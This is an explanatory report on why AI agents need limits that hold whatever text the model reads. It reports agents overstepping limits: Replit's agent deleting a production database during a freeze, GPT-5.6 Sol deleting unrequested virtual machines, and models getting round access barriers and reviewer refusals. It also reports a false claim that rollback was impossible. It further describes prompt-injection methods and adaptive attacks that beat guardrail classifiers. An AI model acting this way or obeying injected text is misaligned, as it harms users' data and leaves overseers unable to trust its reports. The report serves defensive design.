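# Why organisations lack reliable controls that stop AI agents regardless of instruction

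## What an AI agent is and where a limit on it can be placed

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that carries out the actions the model proposes, step after step. The model itself only takes in and produces text, but once an organisation connects it to a mailbox, a payment account or a database, the software can act on that text by sending messages, making payments or altering records. The organisation that puts an agent to work is the deployer, and the company that runs the underlying model, often a different firm, is the provider. Either can set limits on what the agent does, but many of those limits are only written down, in a policy document for staff or in the text that the model reads. Written limits cannot themselves stop a payment. That takes software that the payment has to pass through, which somebody must build and put in the right place.

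Take a company that gives an assistant access to its email and to a payment account, under three rules:

- The assistant may transfer at most 1,000 a day to any one recipient.
- It must do nothing after the company withdraws its access.
- It must never send personal data to an address that the company has not approved.

These rules, adapted from an example in Ray (2026), *What Can Be Enforced?*, require different kinds of knowledge. The daily cap requires a running total for each recipient. The withdrawal rule depends only on whether the company still grants access. The personal data rule requires a person or a system to judge what a passage of text means.

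### One request, step by step

Suppose an employee asks the assistant to pay the invoice that a printing firm emailed this morning. The request goes first to the harness, the ordinary software that passes text to the model and carries out the actions the model outputs. The harness assembles one long text, the prompt, which begins with standing instructions called the system prompt. *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026) lists its usual contents as instructions, a persona, descriptions of the available tools and constraints on behaviour. Here, the system prompt contains the company's three rules and descriptions of three tools, for reading mail, sending mail and transferring money. The employee's request follows it.

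The model cannot open the mailbox. It produces a tool call, a structured request to run a function, which here contains the name of the mail-reading tool and the sender to search for. *How tool use works*, part of Anthropic's developer documentation for its Claude models, states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The harness runs the function, adds the text of the email to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. The model then produces another tool call, to transfer 400 to the printing firm. The harness makes the payment, adds the bank's confirmation to the prompt and sends it to the model again. This time the model produces a sentence telling the employee that the invoice is paid. The loop ends because this output contains no tool call.

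*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same cycle in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls before the model produces its closing message, more than anyone is likely to read as they happen.

Ordinary software always sits between the model's output and the payment, and a check can be placed there. The basic loop has no such check, so the harness runs any well-formed tool call it receives. Microsoft points out in an April 2026 post about its Agent Governance Toolkit that the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking agents to tools, has no built-in step that checks whether a given agent may use a given tool with given arguments at that moment. The software in between also does not always belong to the deployer. Anthropic runs the code for some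 tools, including web search, on its own servers and normally returns the result to the model before the deployer's program receives anything, so a check in the deployer's harness would come too late to stop those calls.

### How outside text becomes an instruction

When the model proposes the transfer, its prompt contains the company's rules, an employee's request and an email from a stranger. These form one sequence of text, with labels showing where each part came from. In the small open models that *HobbyLM* (2026) documents, the labels are plain words at the start of a line that mark the system prompt, the user's request, the model's reply or a tool's result. Many chat models instead use reserved symbols, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes as delimiters that the model learns to parse. In Codex, the labels also rank the messages, with the system's above the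 developer's and the developer's above the user's. The ranking indicates how much weight the model should give each part, and it works to the extent that training has made the model follow it.

Databases once had a similar problem. An attacker could type a database command into a web form, and the database would run it. Engineers solved this by sending commands and data separately, so that the database engine can never interpret the data as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models have no equivalent fix. A model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, and nothing in that process separates instructions from data. Developers can make an attack harder by marking outside text as data or training models to give it less weight, but David C thinks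 there is a good chance that no one will ever solve the problem as completely as engineers did for databases.

In a prompt injection, the model treats text in a document, web page or message as an instruction, though nobody in charge gave it. David C gives the example of a recruitment system that scores CVs, where a candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it for interview. In the payments example, the printing firm's email might contain a sentence asking the assistant to forward the customer list to an outside address. The model may then act on that sentence as if the user had given the instruction (Dongol, 2026, *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*). The attacker needs no access to the company's systems beyond the ability to send it an email.

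A more capable model would still face part of this difficulty. The email might claim to come from the finance director and say that the daily cap is now 50,000, and this might be true. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) studies a similar case, in which a record in an agent's memory falsely asserts authority, and concludes that a model cannot verify such a claim from the content alone. The evidence needed to verify it, such as who logged in and changed the cap, lies outside the text. This is a reason to enforce the cap outside the model too, even if the model follows its legitimate instructions perfectly.

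An instruction-independent control is a limit that holds regardless of what text the model reads or writes. A limit passes this test if it still prevents the forbidden action after the model has produced the tool call for it. The cause of the call doesn't matter, because an injected email, a misreading of the rules and a model pursuing its own aim all lead to the same structured request. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) presents a system intended to meet this test by blocking calls that violate the policy "even when the agent deliberately proposes them".

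### Places for a limit

A deployer or provider can put a limit in any of eight places, and most real systems combine several.

- The prompt: the company writes its rules into the system prompt, and the model reads them along with everything else.
- The model's training: the provider shapes how the model responds to requests and to conflicts between them, and OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, explains how each instruction gets a level of authority that the model should respect.
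- A guardrail model: a trained classifier or a second language model judges whether a text or an action is acceptable, and *Tether* (2026) reports that many production harnesses have such a model review commands before they run.
- A policy engine: ordinary software compares each proposed action with written rules and allows or blocks it.
- Permissions: the bank and the mail system give the agent's account only the access its task needs, which security engineers call least privilege.
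- A sandbox: an isolated environment limits which files, programs and networks the agent can reach.
- A person's approval: the harness holds an action until somebody agrees to it.
- A kill switch: a person or authority halts the running system.

The prompt and the training work only by influencing what the model writes, so neither passes the test above. A guardrail model sits outside the agent's own model, but it also reads text and can be misled by it. Policy engines, permissions and sandboxes can work on names, amounts and addresses, so the wording of an email can't change whether a payment of 1,200 exceeds a limit of 1,000. The harness can hold every payment for approval regardless of what the model writes, but the person who decides may rely on the model's account of what the payment is for. Whether a kill switch works depends mostly on how it is built. Typing "stop" into the conversation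 only gives the model more text to read, whereas cancelling the agent's credentials takes effect at the bank.

The same limit can also appear in two places, which makes it easy to mistake one for the other. Codex describes its sandbox in the prompt, including which folders the agent may write to, but the sandbox itself is separate software. If someone deleted the description, the restriction would still apply, though the agent would waste effort on commands that fail. Without the sandbox, the agent could write anywhere its account allows, even if the prompt still described one.

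### The standard for a security check

Computer security had a standard for such checks long before language models. In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and it worried that a user with a legitimate account might write hostile programs. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to reach data, devices or other programs against a list of what its user may do. An AI agent is in a similar position to that user, because it has legitimate access and issues commands that nobody has reviewed in advance. Anderson required the mechanism to be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

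The requirement that the check always run is now known as complete mediation, the term Saltzer and Schroeder used in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) for the principle that a system must check every access to every object. An agent with several tools easily breaks this principle. Suppose the assistant pays a supplier 400 through the transfer tool, then another 400 through the bank's website using a browser tool, and then proposes a third 400 through the transfer tool. A check that covers only the transfer tool has recorded 400, so it computes a new total of 800 and allows the payment, which brings the amount the supplier has received to 1,200. The check missed the browser payment and therefore also used the wrong total when it assessed the next one.

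Current products have such gaps. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox covers only Codex's own command-line tool, and that tools from outside servers must enforce their own limits. Monitoring calls to a tool may also miss what happens after the call, since one command may start a script that reads a confidential file and uploads it. *Tether* therefore infers what a command is doing from system calls, the requests that a running program makes to the operating system. *Kairos* (2026) places its monitor where data enters and leaves the isolated environment, arguing that a monitor at the level of tool calls can detect only the actions that an agent declares.

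Complete mediation also applies over time. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of systems that save effort by storing the result of an earlier check, because someone may have changed the authority since. If the harness confirms at 9 a.m. that the assistant has access and relies on that answer for the rest of the day, withdrawing access at noon has no effect until the next morning.

Protection from tampering means the agent must not be able to alter the check or the facts the check relies on. An assistant that can edit files should not be able to edit the file that stores the cap. In Agenra the agent may propose calls but may not change the policy, register values or issue approvals. Shivakumar and colleagues caution that the boundary depends on how the surrounding Python program handles its objects, and that it would not contain an agent that could run arbitrary Python code inside that program.

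Anderson's example shows why the check must be small. On a Honeywell computer of the time, the hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But programs read and wrote files through the operating system, most of which ran with that confinement switched off, so the check was not always invoked. Counting the operating system as part of the check would not have solved the problem, because it ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many for anyone to verify. An organisation that trusts a language model to respect the payment cap likewise makes it part of the check, and nobody can examine how a model with billions of learned numerical weights will respond to every possible email.

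Testing by ordinary use does not fill the gap. Saltzer and Schroeder observed that flaws in a protection mechanism go unnoticed in normal use, which seldom includes attempts to get around it. Six months of correct payments are little evidence of how the assistant would handle a hostile invoice. They also advised designers to list what is permitted and refuse everything else. A mistake in a list of approved addresses blocks a legitimate email and someone soon complains, whereas a mistake in a list of banned addresses lets data out and may go unnoticed. The same reasoning favours a check that fails closed, meaning it blocks actions when it breaks or cannot decide.

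Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, and recent systems only partly follow them. Agenra checks each call with a small core written in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify proofs about programs, but the proofs do not cover the Python code that translates the policy and passes calls along. A check like this also cannot enforce a rule that the policy omits. A monitor that meets all of Anderson's requirements and applies the daily cap without error will still let the assistant pay 1,000 to each of fifty recipients in an afternoon, because the company never set a limit on the total.

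## Why telling a model not to do something is not a control

A company that writes "never transfer more than 1,000 a day" into a system prompt will usually get an assistant that keeps to the cap. The argument against relying on that sentence doesn't assume that models are disobedient or badly made. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A model follows any given instruction with a probability below one.
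2. Text from outsiders reaches the model by the same route as the rules.
3. An agent takes many actions.
4. Therefore an agent whose limits exist only as text will eventually break one of them.

At each step, a model computes a probability for every token it could write next, and the software around it picks one. Training and instructions can make a forbidden action, such as a transfer, very unlikely, but they don't remove it from the possible outputs. Always picking the most likely token doesn't solve this, because a different email or a longer conversation can change which token is most likely.

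The second premise means that the probability of a breach depends on the prompt as well as the model. The printing firm's email is in the same prompt as the company's rules, so an outsider can choose words that make a breach more likely.

One request can already lead to hundreds of tool calls, but only the occasions on which the agent could break the rule matter, and these are fewer. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, count only these occasions. An assistant that is only reading mail, for example, has no chance to exceed a payment cap.

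### How small failure rates add up

If an agent has a probability p of breaking a rule on each action, and the actions are independent, the chance that it breaks the rule at least once in n actions is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. An agent that breaks the rule on average once in 1,000 actions has about a 10% chance of breaking it within 100 actions, 63% within 1,000 and over 99% within 5,000. To cut the chance over 1,000 actions to 1%, the agent would have to break the rule only about once in 100,000 actions.

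Real failures are rarely independent. Even if the average stays at one failure per 1,000 actions, the chance of seeing at least one can be very different from what independence would predict. If one agent in 1,000 has a setup that makes it fail at every action and the rest never fail, a company with a single agent has only a 0.1% chance of any breach, but an affected company would have a breach at every action. If failures instead come exactly 1,000 actions apart, every company will have one within 1,000 actions. Without knowing how failures are related, one can only say that the chance of at least one in 1,000 actions is between 0.1% and 100%.

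Shen and colleagues prove a result that does not require the occasions to be independent. Suppose the chance of a breach on each occasion, given none before it, is at least some fixed ε > 0. Each occasion then multiplies the chance of having had no breach by at most 1 − ε, so the chance of at least one breach in n occasions is at least 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ, which approaches certainty as n grows. The conclusion can fail if the risk keeps shrinking. If the risk starts at 1 in 1,000 and halves on every occasion, the total chance of a breach never exceeds 1 in 500. So "eventually" in the fourth step depends on the risk not shrinking too quickly.

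Tests of prompt injection suggest that failures cluster in certain situations. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports tests of the Anthropic model by the security firm Gray Swan. A single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time, at least one of ten attempts succeeded 33.6% of the time, and at least one of 100 succeeded 63% of the time. If the attempts had been independent, the last two figures would have been about 38% and 99%, so the model probably resists nearly every attack in some situations and fails quickly in others. Success rates also depend heavily on the setting. VentureBeat reports that the next version, Claude Opus 4.6, withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, 17.8% of first attempts succeeded, and the breach rate reached 78.6% by the 200th.

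Clustering helps a company whose agent works in a resistant setting, but the company may not know whether it does. Clustering also means that agents can fail together, because an attacker who finds wording that works on one agent can try it on every other agent that runs the same model.

### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community and events business for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs software from plain-language requests. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, he had given the agent a file of standing instructions to make no changes without explicit permission and to show every proposed change first. He had also declared a "code and action freeze". SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding* mentions eleven warnings in capital letters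 and adds that Replit's design offered no way to enforce a freeze.

On 18 July Lemkin posted that the agent had deleted the production database, which held the app's live data, including records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. The agent then wrote that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and on 19 July he reported that it had worked. The next day he attempted another freeze, which the agent broke within seconds, according to The Register's report in the AI Incident Database's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025).

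The damage was smaller than many headlines implied. The data was real but the app was a demonstration, and Lemkin estimated that he lost about 100 hours of work. The Stack called the app a pet project and pointed out that Replit's documentation described a rollback that covered database changes.

Both sides agree that an agent working in development deleted data from the production database. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, confirmed this on 20 July and called it "unacceptable". Replit was then using one database for previews, testing and the live app. There is much less evidence about why the agent did it. The widely repeated explanation, that it "panicked" when the database appeared empty, comes from the agent's own messages. A language model writes such messages the way it writes any other text, by continuing the conversation, which here included an angry user demanding an explanation.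 SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025) notes that the same agent had also made a false claim about the backups, which Replit attributed to hallucination. Lemkin told Fortune that he would have challenged that claim if he had known what he has since learned.

Even the command that deleted the data became public through a screenshot of the agent's description of it. The Stack observed that Lemkin had not posted his exact prompts or the full sequence of events. Without those, outsiders cannot tell whether the agent misread the freeze, lost track of it or gave something else more weight.

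Replit's main remedy did not depend on knowing the answer. Masad announced an automatic separation of development and production databases "to prevent this categorically", along with a planning mode in which the agent could discuss changes without making them. An agent confined to the development database has no direct way to delete live records, even if it misunderstands an instruction. Its changes could still delete live data indirectly, but only once the user publishes the app. According to Replit's current documentation, structural changes the agent has made to the development database, including deleted columns and tables, carry over to the production database on publishing.

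### Training a model to rank its instructions

Providers try to weaken the second premise by training models to follow an instruction hierarchy, a ranking of which messages take priority. OpenAI puts tool outputs, including web pages and emails, at the bottom, below system, developer and user messages.

*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) defines the intended behaviour by narrowing down the set of all possible responses. Each instruction, from the highest rank to the lowest, removes the responses that don't satisfy it. If an instruction would remove every remaining response, the model should ignore it. In the payments example, the company's cap first removes every response that would transfer more than 1,000. Some of the remaining responses satisfy an employee's request to pay 400, so the model should follow it. None satisfy an emailed demand for an immediate transfer of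 5,000, so the model should ignore it.

Guo and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-5 Mini to behave this way. Each training task pairs a high-ranking instruction, such as never to reveal a PIN, with a short program that checks whether a response obeyed it. A second model writes a lower-ranking message meant to cause a breach, tries it out and revises it. GPT-5 Mini then responds, the program scores the responses, and training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Some tasks contain harmless requests that only look forbidden, because a model could otherwise score well by refusing anything that mentions a password.

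Across 16 sets of tests, the model followed the higher-ranking instruction in 94.1% of cases, up from 84.1%. Against human testers who adapted their attacks, the rate rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. On one test of conflicts between system and developer instructions, it stayed at 86%.

No program executes the definition while an agent is working. Training only makes the model's responses match it more often. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) describes how a model can still give too much internal weight to a lower-ranking request. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that training fixes the labels, that existing models learn fewer than five levels, and that nobody knows whether they can generalise to many more. A company therefore cannot count on the built-in labels to express that its finance director outranks a department head, who outranks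 a contractor.

Ranking instructions by source does little to protect a rule when the same person gives both the rule and the task, as in Lemkin's case. It can even weaken a rule that comes from a lower-ranked source. For example, a legal hold on certain records may appear only in a document the agent opens, and a model trained to put the user's request above documents may disregard the hold.

### How well current models obey

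Models now do very well on short tests, but long tasks are harder for them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in tests GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, had a 99.99% success rate at resisting users' attempts to override higher-ranking instructions, and a 99.79% success rate at resisting malicious instructions hidden in outside content. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) found that most of the models it tested did extremely well on single exchanges, but many drifted from their goals in long contexts.

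Shen and colleagues isolated one reason agents break rules, which is that a long conversation has passed since the user gave them. In a typical scenario, a user asks an agent to clean up an inbox but to get approval before deleting anything. After a long, harmless conversation, the user asks the agent to resume. There is no attacker, and nobody has withdrawn the rule. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the task by breaking the rule in 12.4% of runs. The rate was 1.0% when the user repeated the rule on resuming, or when the conversation in between was short. The long conversations ran to only about 6,000 tokens, a small fraction of what such a model can read.

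Other instructions can weaken a rule without mentioning it. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished*, gave four models tasks that they could not complete within the documented rules. In one, the agent had to shrink a store of records below a size limit, but could do so only by deleting records under a legal hold. The agent could always stop and report the problem. The models broke the rules in 29.2% of runs, and in 58.3% when the researchers added prompts to keep going until the work was done. The one commercial model went from zero to 27.1%. Developers often add such prompts because they improve results on long tasks.

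Agents can overstep even without such prompts. Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, built 648 tasks that each offered a permitted route and a tempting unauthorised shortcut. An agent asked to draft a follow-up email, for example, might search a manager's mailbox for useful details. The most capable of the 13 models overstepped in 43% to 61% of runs. Llama 4 Maverick overstepped least, in 3% of runs, but completed only 27% of the tasks. These rates do not measure ordinary use, because the researchers designed the tasks to tempt agents and some of the boundaries were unstated professional norms. For 86% of the tasks they analysed, however, at least one run succeeded without overstepping, so the shortcuts were mostly unnecessary.

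OpenAI's workplace tests are the most direct evidence of what a written rule achieves. OpenAI placed models in email, messaging and sales software, with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions designed to cause mistakes. It ran the tests with and without a written confirmation policy, which told the model when it must pause for the user's approval.

| Unwanted outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
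|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data exfiltration | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Destructive actions | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The policy was worth writing because it cut the older model's unauthorised transactions by four fifths. But even with the policy, the newer model still made them in about one case in 23, and the policy had no measurable effect on that model's data leaks.

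Results also depend heavily on the test. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published two months earlier, Sol scored 98% on a test of whether it asked for confirmation of financial transactions. The same document describes a case inside the company in which a user authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines, numbered 1, 2 and 3. When Sol could not find them, it deleted work on machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking.

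### Whether obedience could become good enough

The best counterargument is that failure rates are falling fast, and that companies already trust employees who sometimes break rules. When a barrier such as an access error blocked a task, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 19%. When a second model that reviews commands refused one, Sol tried to get past the refusal in 5% of runs and Astra in none. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Anthropic's Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. If this trend continues, a model could become more dependable than the people who now do the same work.

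For many tasks that would be enough. If an agent sorts 1,000 emails a day and breaks a filing rule once in every 10,000, somebody has to move a misplaced email about every ten days, which is too small a problem to need a separate control.

The reply is much weaker for actions that are rare and cannot be undone. Suppose an agent has 100 opportunities a day to delete live data. If it wrongly does so at 1 in 10,000 of them, and each failure is independent, the chance of at least one deletion within a year is 97%. At one in a million, the chance is still 3.6%, which few companies would accept if the data were the only copy of their customers' records. A company can budget for small losses because they average out over a year, but it cannot budget this way for a loss that would close it.

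The company would also struggle to confirm that it had reached a failure rate of one in a million. If a test produces no failures in n independent trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n at the usual 95% confidence level, or 2.3% for 129 trials. Showing a rate below one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure, and those trials would have to resemble what the agent will encounter at work, including hostile messages that nobody has written yet. OpenAI similarly warns that Astra's perfect scores do not establish that the model will respect every restriction elsewhere.

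Progress has also been uneven. GPT-5.6 went beyond what users intended more often than GPT-5.5 had, and Sol's score for not overwriting users' data fell from 88% to 83%. Astra then improved on Sol in OpenAI's later tests of restrictions. A company that upgrades its model therefore gets a different failure rate with the same system prompt. It will probably also give a better model more to do, and if the model takes ten times as many actions at a tenth of the failure rate, the number of failures stays the same.

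Checks outside the model also fail, through bugs or access routes that nobody blocked. But engineers can search for those faults by reading the code and listing the routes. If an agent has no way to reach the live database, the company doesn't need to estimate how often the model would try to delete it.

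## Models that judge other models' actions

A company that doesn't trust its agent to follow the rules can have a second model, called a guardrail model, check the agent's work without changing the agent. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) describes guardrail models as mainstream tools for moderating content that developers have recently extended to agents. They are appealing because they can apply rules that depend on meaning, such as the company's rule on personal data.

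### From text to verdict

Llama Guard 4 is an open model from Meta with 12 billion parameters, or learned weights. It checks a conversation against 14 categories of forbidden content, including violent crime and privacy, and outputs either "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the category's code. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* gives one prompt for checking a user's message and another for checking the reply from the model being monitored. Ordinary software then blocks the text or lets it through, depending on the verdict.

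Because the guardrail is itself a language model, each verdict has a probability. Software can block any action whose probability of being "unsafe" is above a threshold that the company chooses. Lowering the threshold lets fewer unsafe actions through but blocks more safe ones.

*Think Before You Act* (2026) describes JevAct, a system that asks a judge model yes-or-no questions before an airline agent changes a booking, such as whether the user asked for the cancellation. It uses a cautious threshold, counting an answer as "no" only if the judge gives "yes" a probability of 5% or less. On 260 labelled calls, the judge wrongly objected to 2 of the 159 correct ones but caught only 32 of the 101 incorrect ones. The questions were partly at fault, since none of them covered the error in 42 of the incorrect calls. The best threshold also varies between judges. On shorter inputs, a smaller version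 of the judge caught 8 of 69 incorrect calls at the 5% threshold and 16 at 10%, with no false blocks at either. A company that replaces its judge model therefore has to set the threshold again.

### Before, after or at the action

An input filter checks text before it reaches the agent's model. Meta trained one such filter, Llama Prompt Guard 2, on a large collection of known attacks. Its versions, with 86 million and 22 million parameters, are tiny by current standards. The security firm Lakera also applies its filters to tool results, which it treats as untrusted. In the payments example, an input filter would search the printing firm's email for a hidden instruction. It cannot check the assistant's later actions, so it would miss a payment that exceeds the cap because the assistant misread a genuine invoice.

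An output filter checks the text a model writes for the user, which works for a chatbot because the harm is usually in that text. An agent that makes a payment writes its closing message afterwards, so blocking the message would hide the payment from the user without preventing it. According to NVIDIA's published description of Llama Guard 4, filtering inputs reduced violations more than filtering outputs did in some internal tests, but it also led to more refusals.

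A model that judges proposed actions reads a tool call before the harness runs it, usually with the user's request and the history so far. It can therefore catch a bad payment whether an attack or a mistake caused it. But the harness has to wait for the verdict. Google Cloud lets developers run its supervisor agents in blocking or non-blocking mode. In non-blocking mode, the main agent continues while the supervisor is still assessing, so the supervisor can alert somebody to a bad payment but may be too late to prevent it.

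### A commercial product and an open one

Microsoft offers guardrails in Foundry, its platform for building agents. Developers choose which risks to detect and can scan for them in the user's input, the tool call, the tool's response or the final output. For hate or violence, they also set how severe the content must be before the system flags it. The versions for agents are still in preview.

One of these controls, Task Adherence, judges proposed actions. It receives the list of tools, the messages and the planned tool call, and returns whether it detected a risk, with a reason if it did. In an example from Microsoft, a customer asks how much data they have used this month, and the agent is about to change their data plan. Task Adherence flags the mismatch, and the developer's system can then block the call or pass it to a person.

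Two details of these products could leave tool calls unchecked. A guardrail assigned to an agent replaces the one on its underlying model, so if the agent's guardrail doesn't include a check on tool calls, they aren't scanned. Task Adherence also returns an error for inputs over 100,000 characters, or roughly 16,000 words. An agent whose history includes many long documents could exceed that limit. The developer has to decide whether an error blocks the call, and if it doesn't, the call runs unchecked.

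Llama Guard 4 is the open counterpart, which a company can download and run on its own computers. In Meta's tests on English text, it caught 69% of unsafe outputs and wrongly flagged 11% of safe ones. Meta built it to judge content. Only one of its categories, abuse of code interpreters, concerns tool calls, and none covers a transfer of 1,200 when the cap is 1,000.

### The arithmetic of rare harm

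Suppose a company's agents make 100,000 tool calls, of which 10 are harmful. A guardrail that catches 95% of harmful calls and wrongly blocks 1% of permitted ones would stop about 9.5 harmful calls and 1,000 permitted ones. Only about one blocked call in 106 would be harmful, so anyone reviewing them might reasonably stop reading closely. For half of the blocks to be correct, the guardrail could wrongly block only about one permitted call in 10,500.

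Measured error rates are often worse than this. *ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested guardrails on individual tool calls from recorded agent runs. One set contained 1,220 calls from prompt-injection tests, 352 of them unsafe. The table applies each model's results on that set to the 100,000 calls above. The false-block rates are calculated from the paper's reported accuracy and catch rates.

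| Guardrail | Unsafe calls caught | Permitted calls blocked | Harmful calls stopped, of 10 | Permitted calls blocked, of 99,990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 62% | 10 | 62,200 |
| TS-Guard | 89% | 7% | 8.9 | 7,400 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 22% | 4% | 2.2 | 3,800 |
| Qwen3Guard | 1.7% | 1.5% | 0.2 | 1,500 |

The last column probably overstates how often guardrails would block harmless calls in ordinary work. Many of the permitted calls came from runs that contained an attack, and several guardrails flagged harmless calls because hostile text appeared earlier in the history. Even so, a guardrail would need a far lower false-block rate than any in the table to block calls without annoying a company's staff.

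Overall accuracy can hide these differences. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard was 70.6% accurate on this set but caught only 6 of the 352 unsafe calls. A guardrail that approved every call would have been 71.1% accurate.

### How well they judge tool calls

Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard 3 did much better when the user's own request was malicious, catching 85% and 81% of unsafe calls, probably because they were trained to recognise harmful content, which malicious requests usually contain. A transfer of 400 to the wrong account looks just like one to the right account, so a judge can detect the error only by comparing the call with what the user asked for.

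Training on tool calls helps with this. Mou and colleagues built TS-Guard, the second model in the table, for that purpose. In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on pairs of agent runs that are identical up to one step, where one run takes a safe action and the other an unsafe one. Their training data also includes harmless uses of the same tools, so the model cannot simply learn that certain tools are dangerous. StepGuard reached 95.7% accuracy on calls from the prompt-injection tests, compared with 93.9% for GPT-5.4. On calls from malicious requests, StepGuard scored 73.8% and GPT-5.4 scored 68.8%, both below the much older Llama Guard 3 at 82.2%. A company choosing a guardrail therefore has to know whether it expects prompt injection or malicious requests.

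Developers have an interest in their own guardrail scoring well, so evaluations by people without a competing model are more informative. *TraceSafe* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 general-purpose language models and 7 specialised guardrails on more than 1,000 agent runs covering 12 kinds of risk. The general-purpose models consistently did better. Performance correlated strongly (0.79) with skill at reading structured data, but hardly at all with resistance to jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safety training. This makes sense because a tool call is structured data, and a model that misreads the fields cannot judge the action.

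A guardrail's effect also depends on what the system does after the guardrail flags a problem. Mou and colleagues first tested TS-Guard in a system that ends the whole task when it detects a problem. With GPT-4o as the agent, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 56% to 1%, but the share of legitimate tasks completed also fell, from 27% to 21%. When the guardrail instead explained its objection and let the agent try again, attacks still succeeded only about 1% of the time, and the agent completed 43% of the tasks. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026), which presents a rival guardrail, reports that in its own tests TS-Guard suppressed attacks largely by blocking or discouraging action, which often interfered with the legitimate task.

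### Scores against new and adaptive attacks

Most published scores come from fixed collections of examples, which guardrail developers can see. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten open guardrails on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. The best model overall, Qwen3Guard, fell from 91.0% accuracy on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. It may have seen the public prompts in training or learned their style, but Young's data don't show which.

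Young reports that every model scored lower on the new prompts, but part of the fall comes from the mix of prompts. Of the new prompts, 135 were harmful and only 10 harmless, so a guardrail that approves nearly everything would score worse on them. The larger version of Llama Guard 3 dropped from 51.1% to 24.8%, although the study's counts imply that it caught about a fifth of the harmful prompts in both the public and new sets. Qwen3Guard did get worse at catching harmful prompts. By the same calculation, it caught about 90% of those in the public set and 30% of those in the new one. Young also wrote the new prompts, and may have favoured styles likely to get past the guardrails.

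A harder test lets the attacker watch the defence and revise the attack. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven defences against prompt injection this way, including two separate classifiers that filter what the agent reads. Averaged over the defences, the best attack on each succeeded 21.7% of the time when attacks were fixed in advance and 41.8% when they adapted. With a different model as the agent, the rise was 11.5 percentage points. Some of the increase comes from the choice of cases, since the fixed attacks ran on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on 40 that the researchers had selected as vulnerable. Still, several defences that had looked strong against fixed attacks, including one of the classifiers, did far worse against adaptive attacks, which succeeded up to 50% of the time.

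*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) summarises an earlier round of such tests with more drastic results. Original evaluations of most of the defences reported that almost no attacks succeeded. When attackers adapted, most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time, including the filters Prompt Guard and Google's Model Armor. The paper concludes that guardrail models give no guarantee against an attacker who adapts, but are still useful as one layer among several.

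A company whose agent reads email from anyone should expect such an attacker. If the agent reads only internal documents, the company may never face one, and the fixed tests are a fairer guide.

### Is a guardrail model instruction-independent?

Part of this arrangement works regardless of instruction. If the harness sends every tool call to the guardrail model and runs only approved calls, nothing in an email can make the harness skip that step. The agent also cannot change the guardrail's weights or threshold.

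The verdict, however, depends on text that the agent or an attacker wrote. Meta warns that Llama Guard 4 may be vulnerable to prompt injection because it is a language model. Verdicts can also change without an attack. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle* (2025) tested five guardrails and found that adding one harmless, irrelevant document to their input could flip their judgements. Young found that two guardrails sometimes wrote the harmful content they were supposed to judge instead of judging it.

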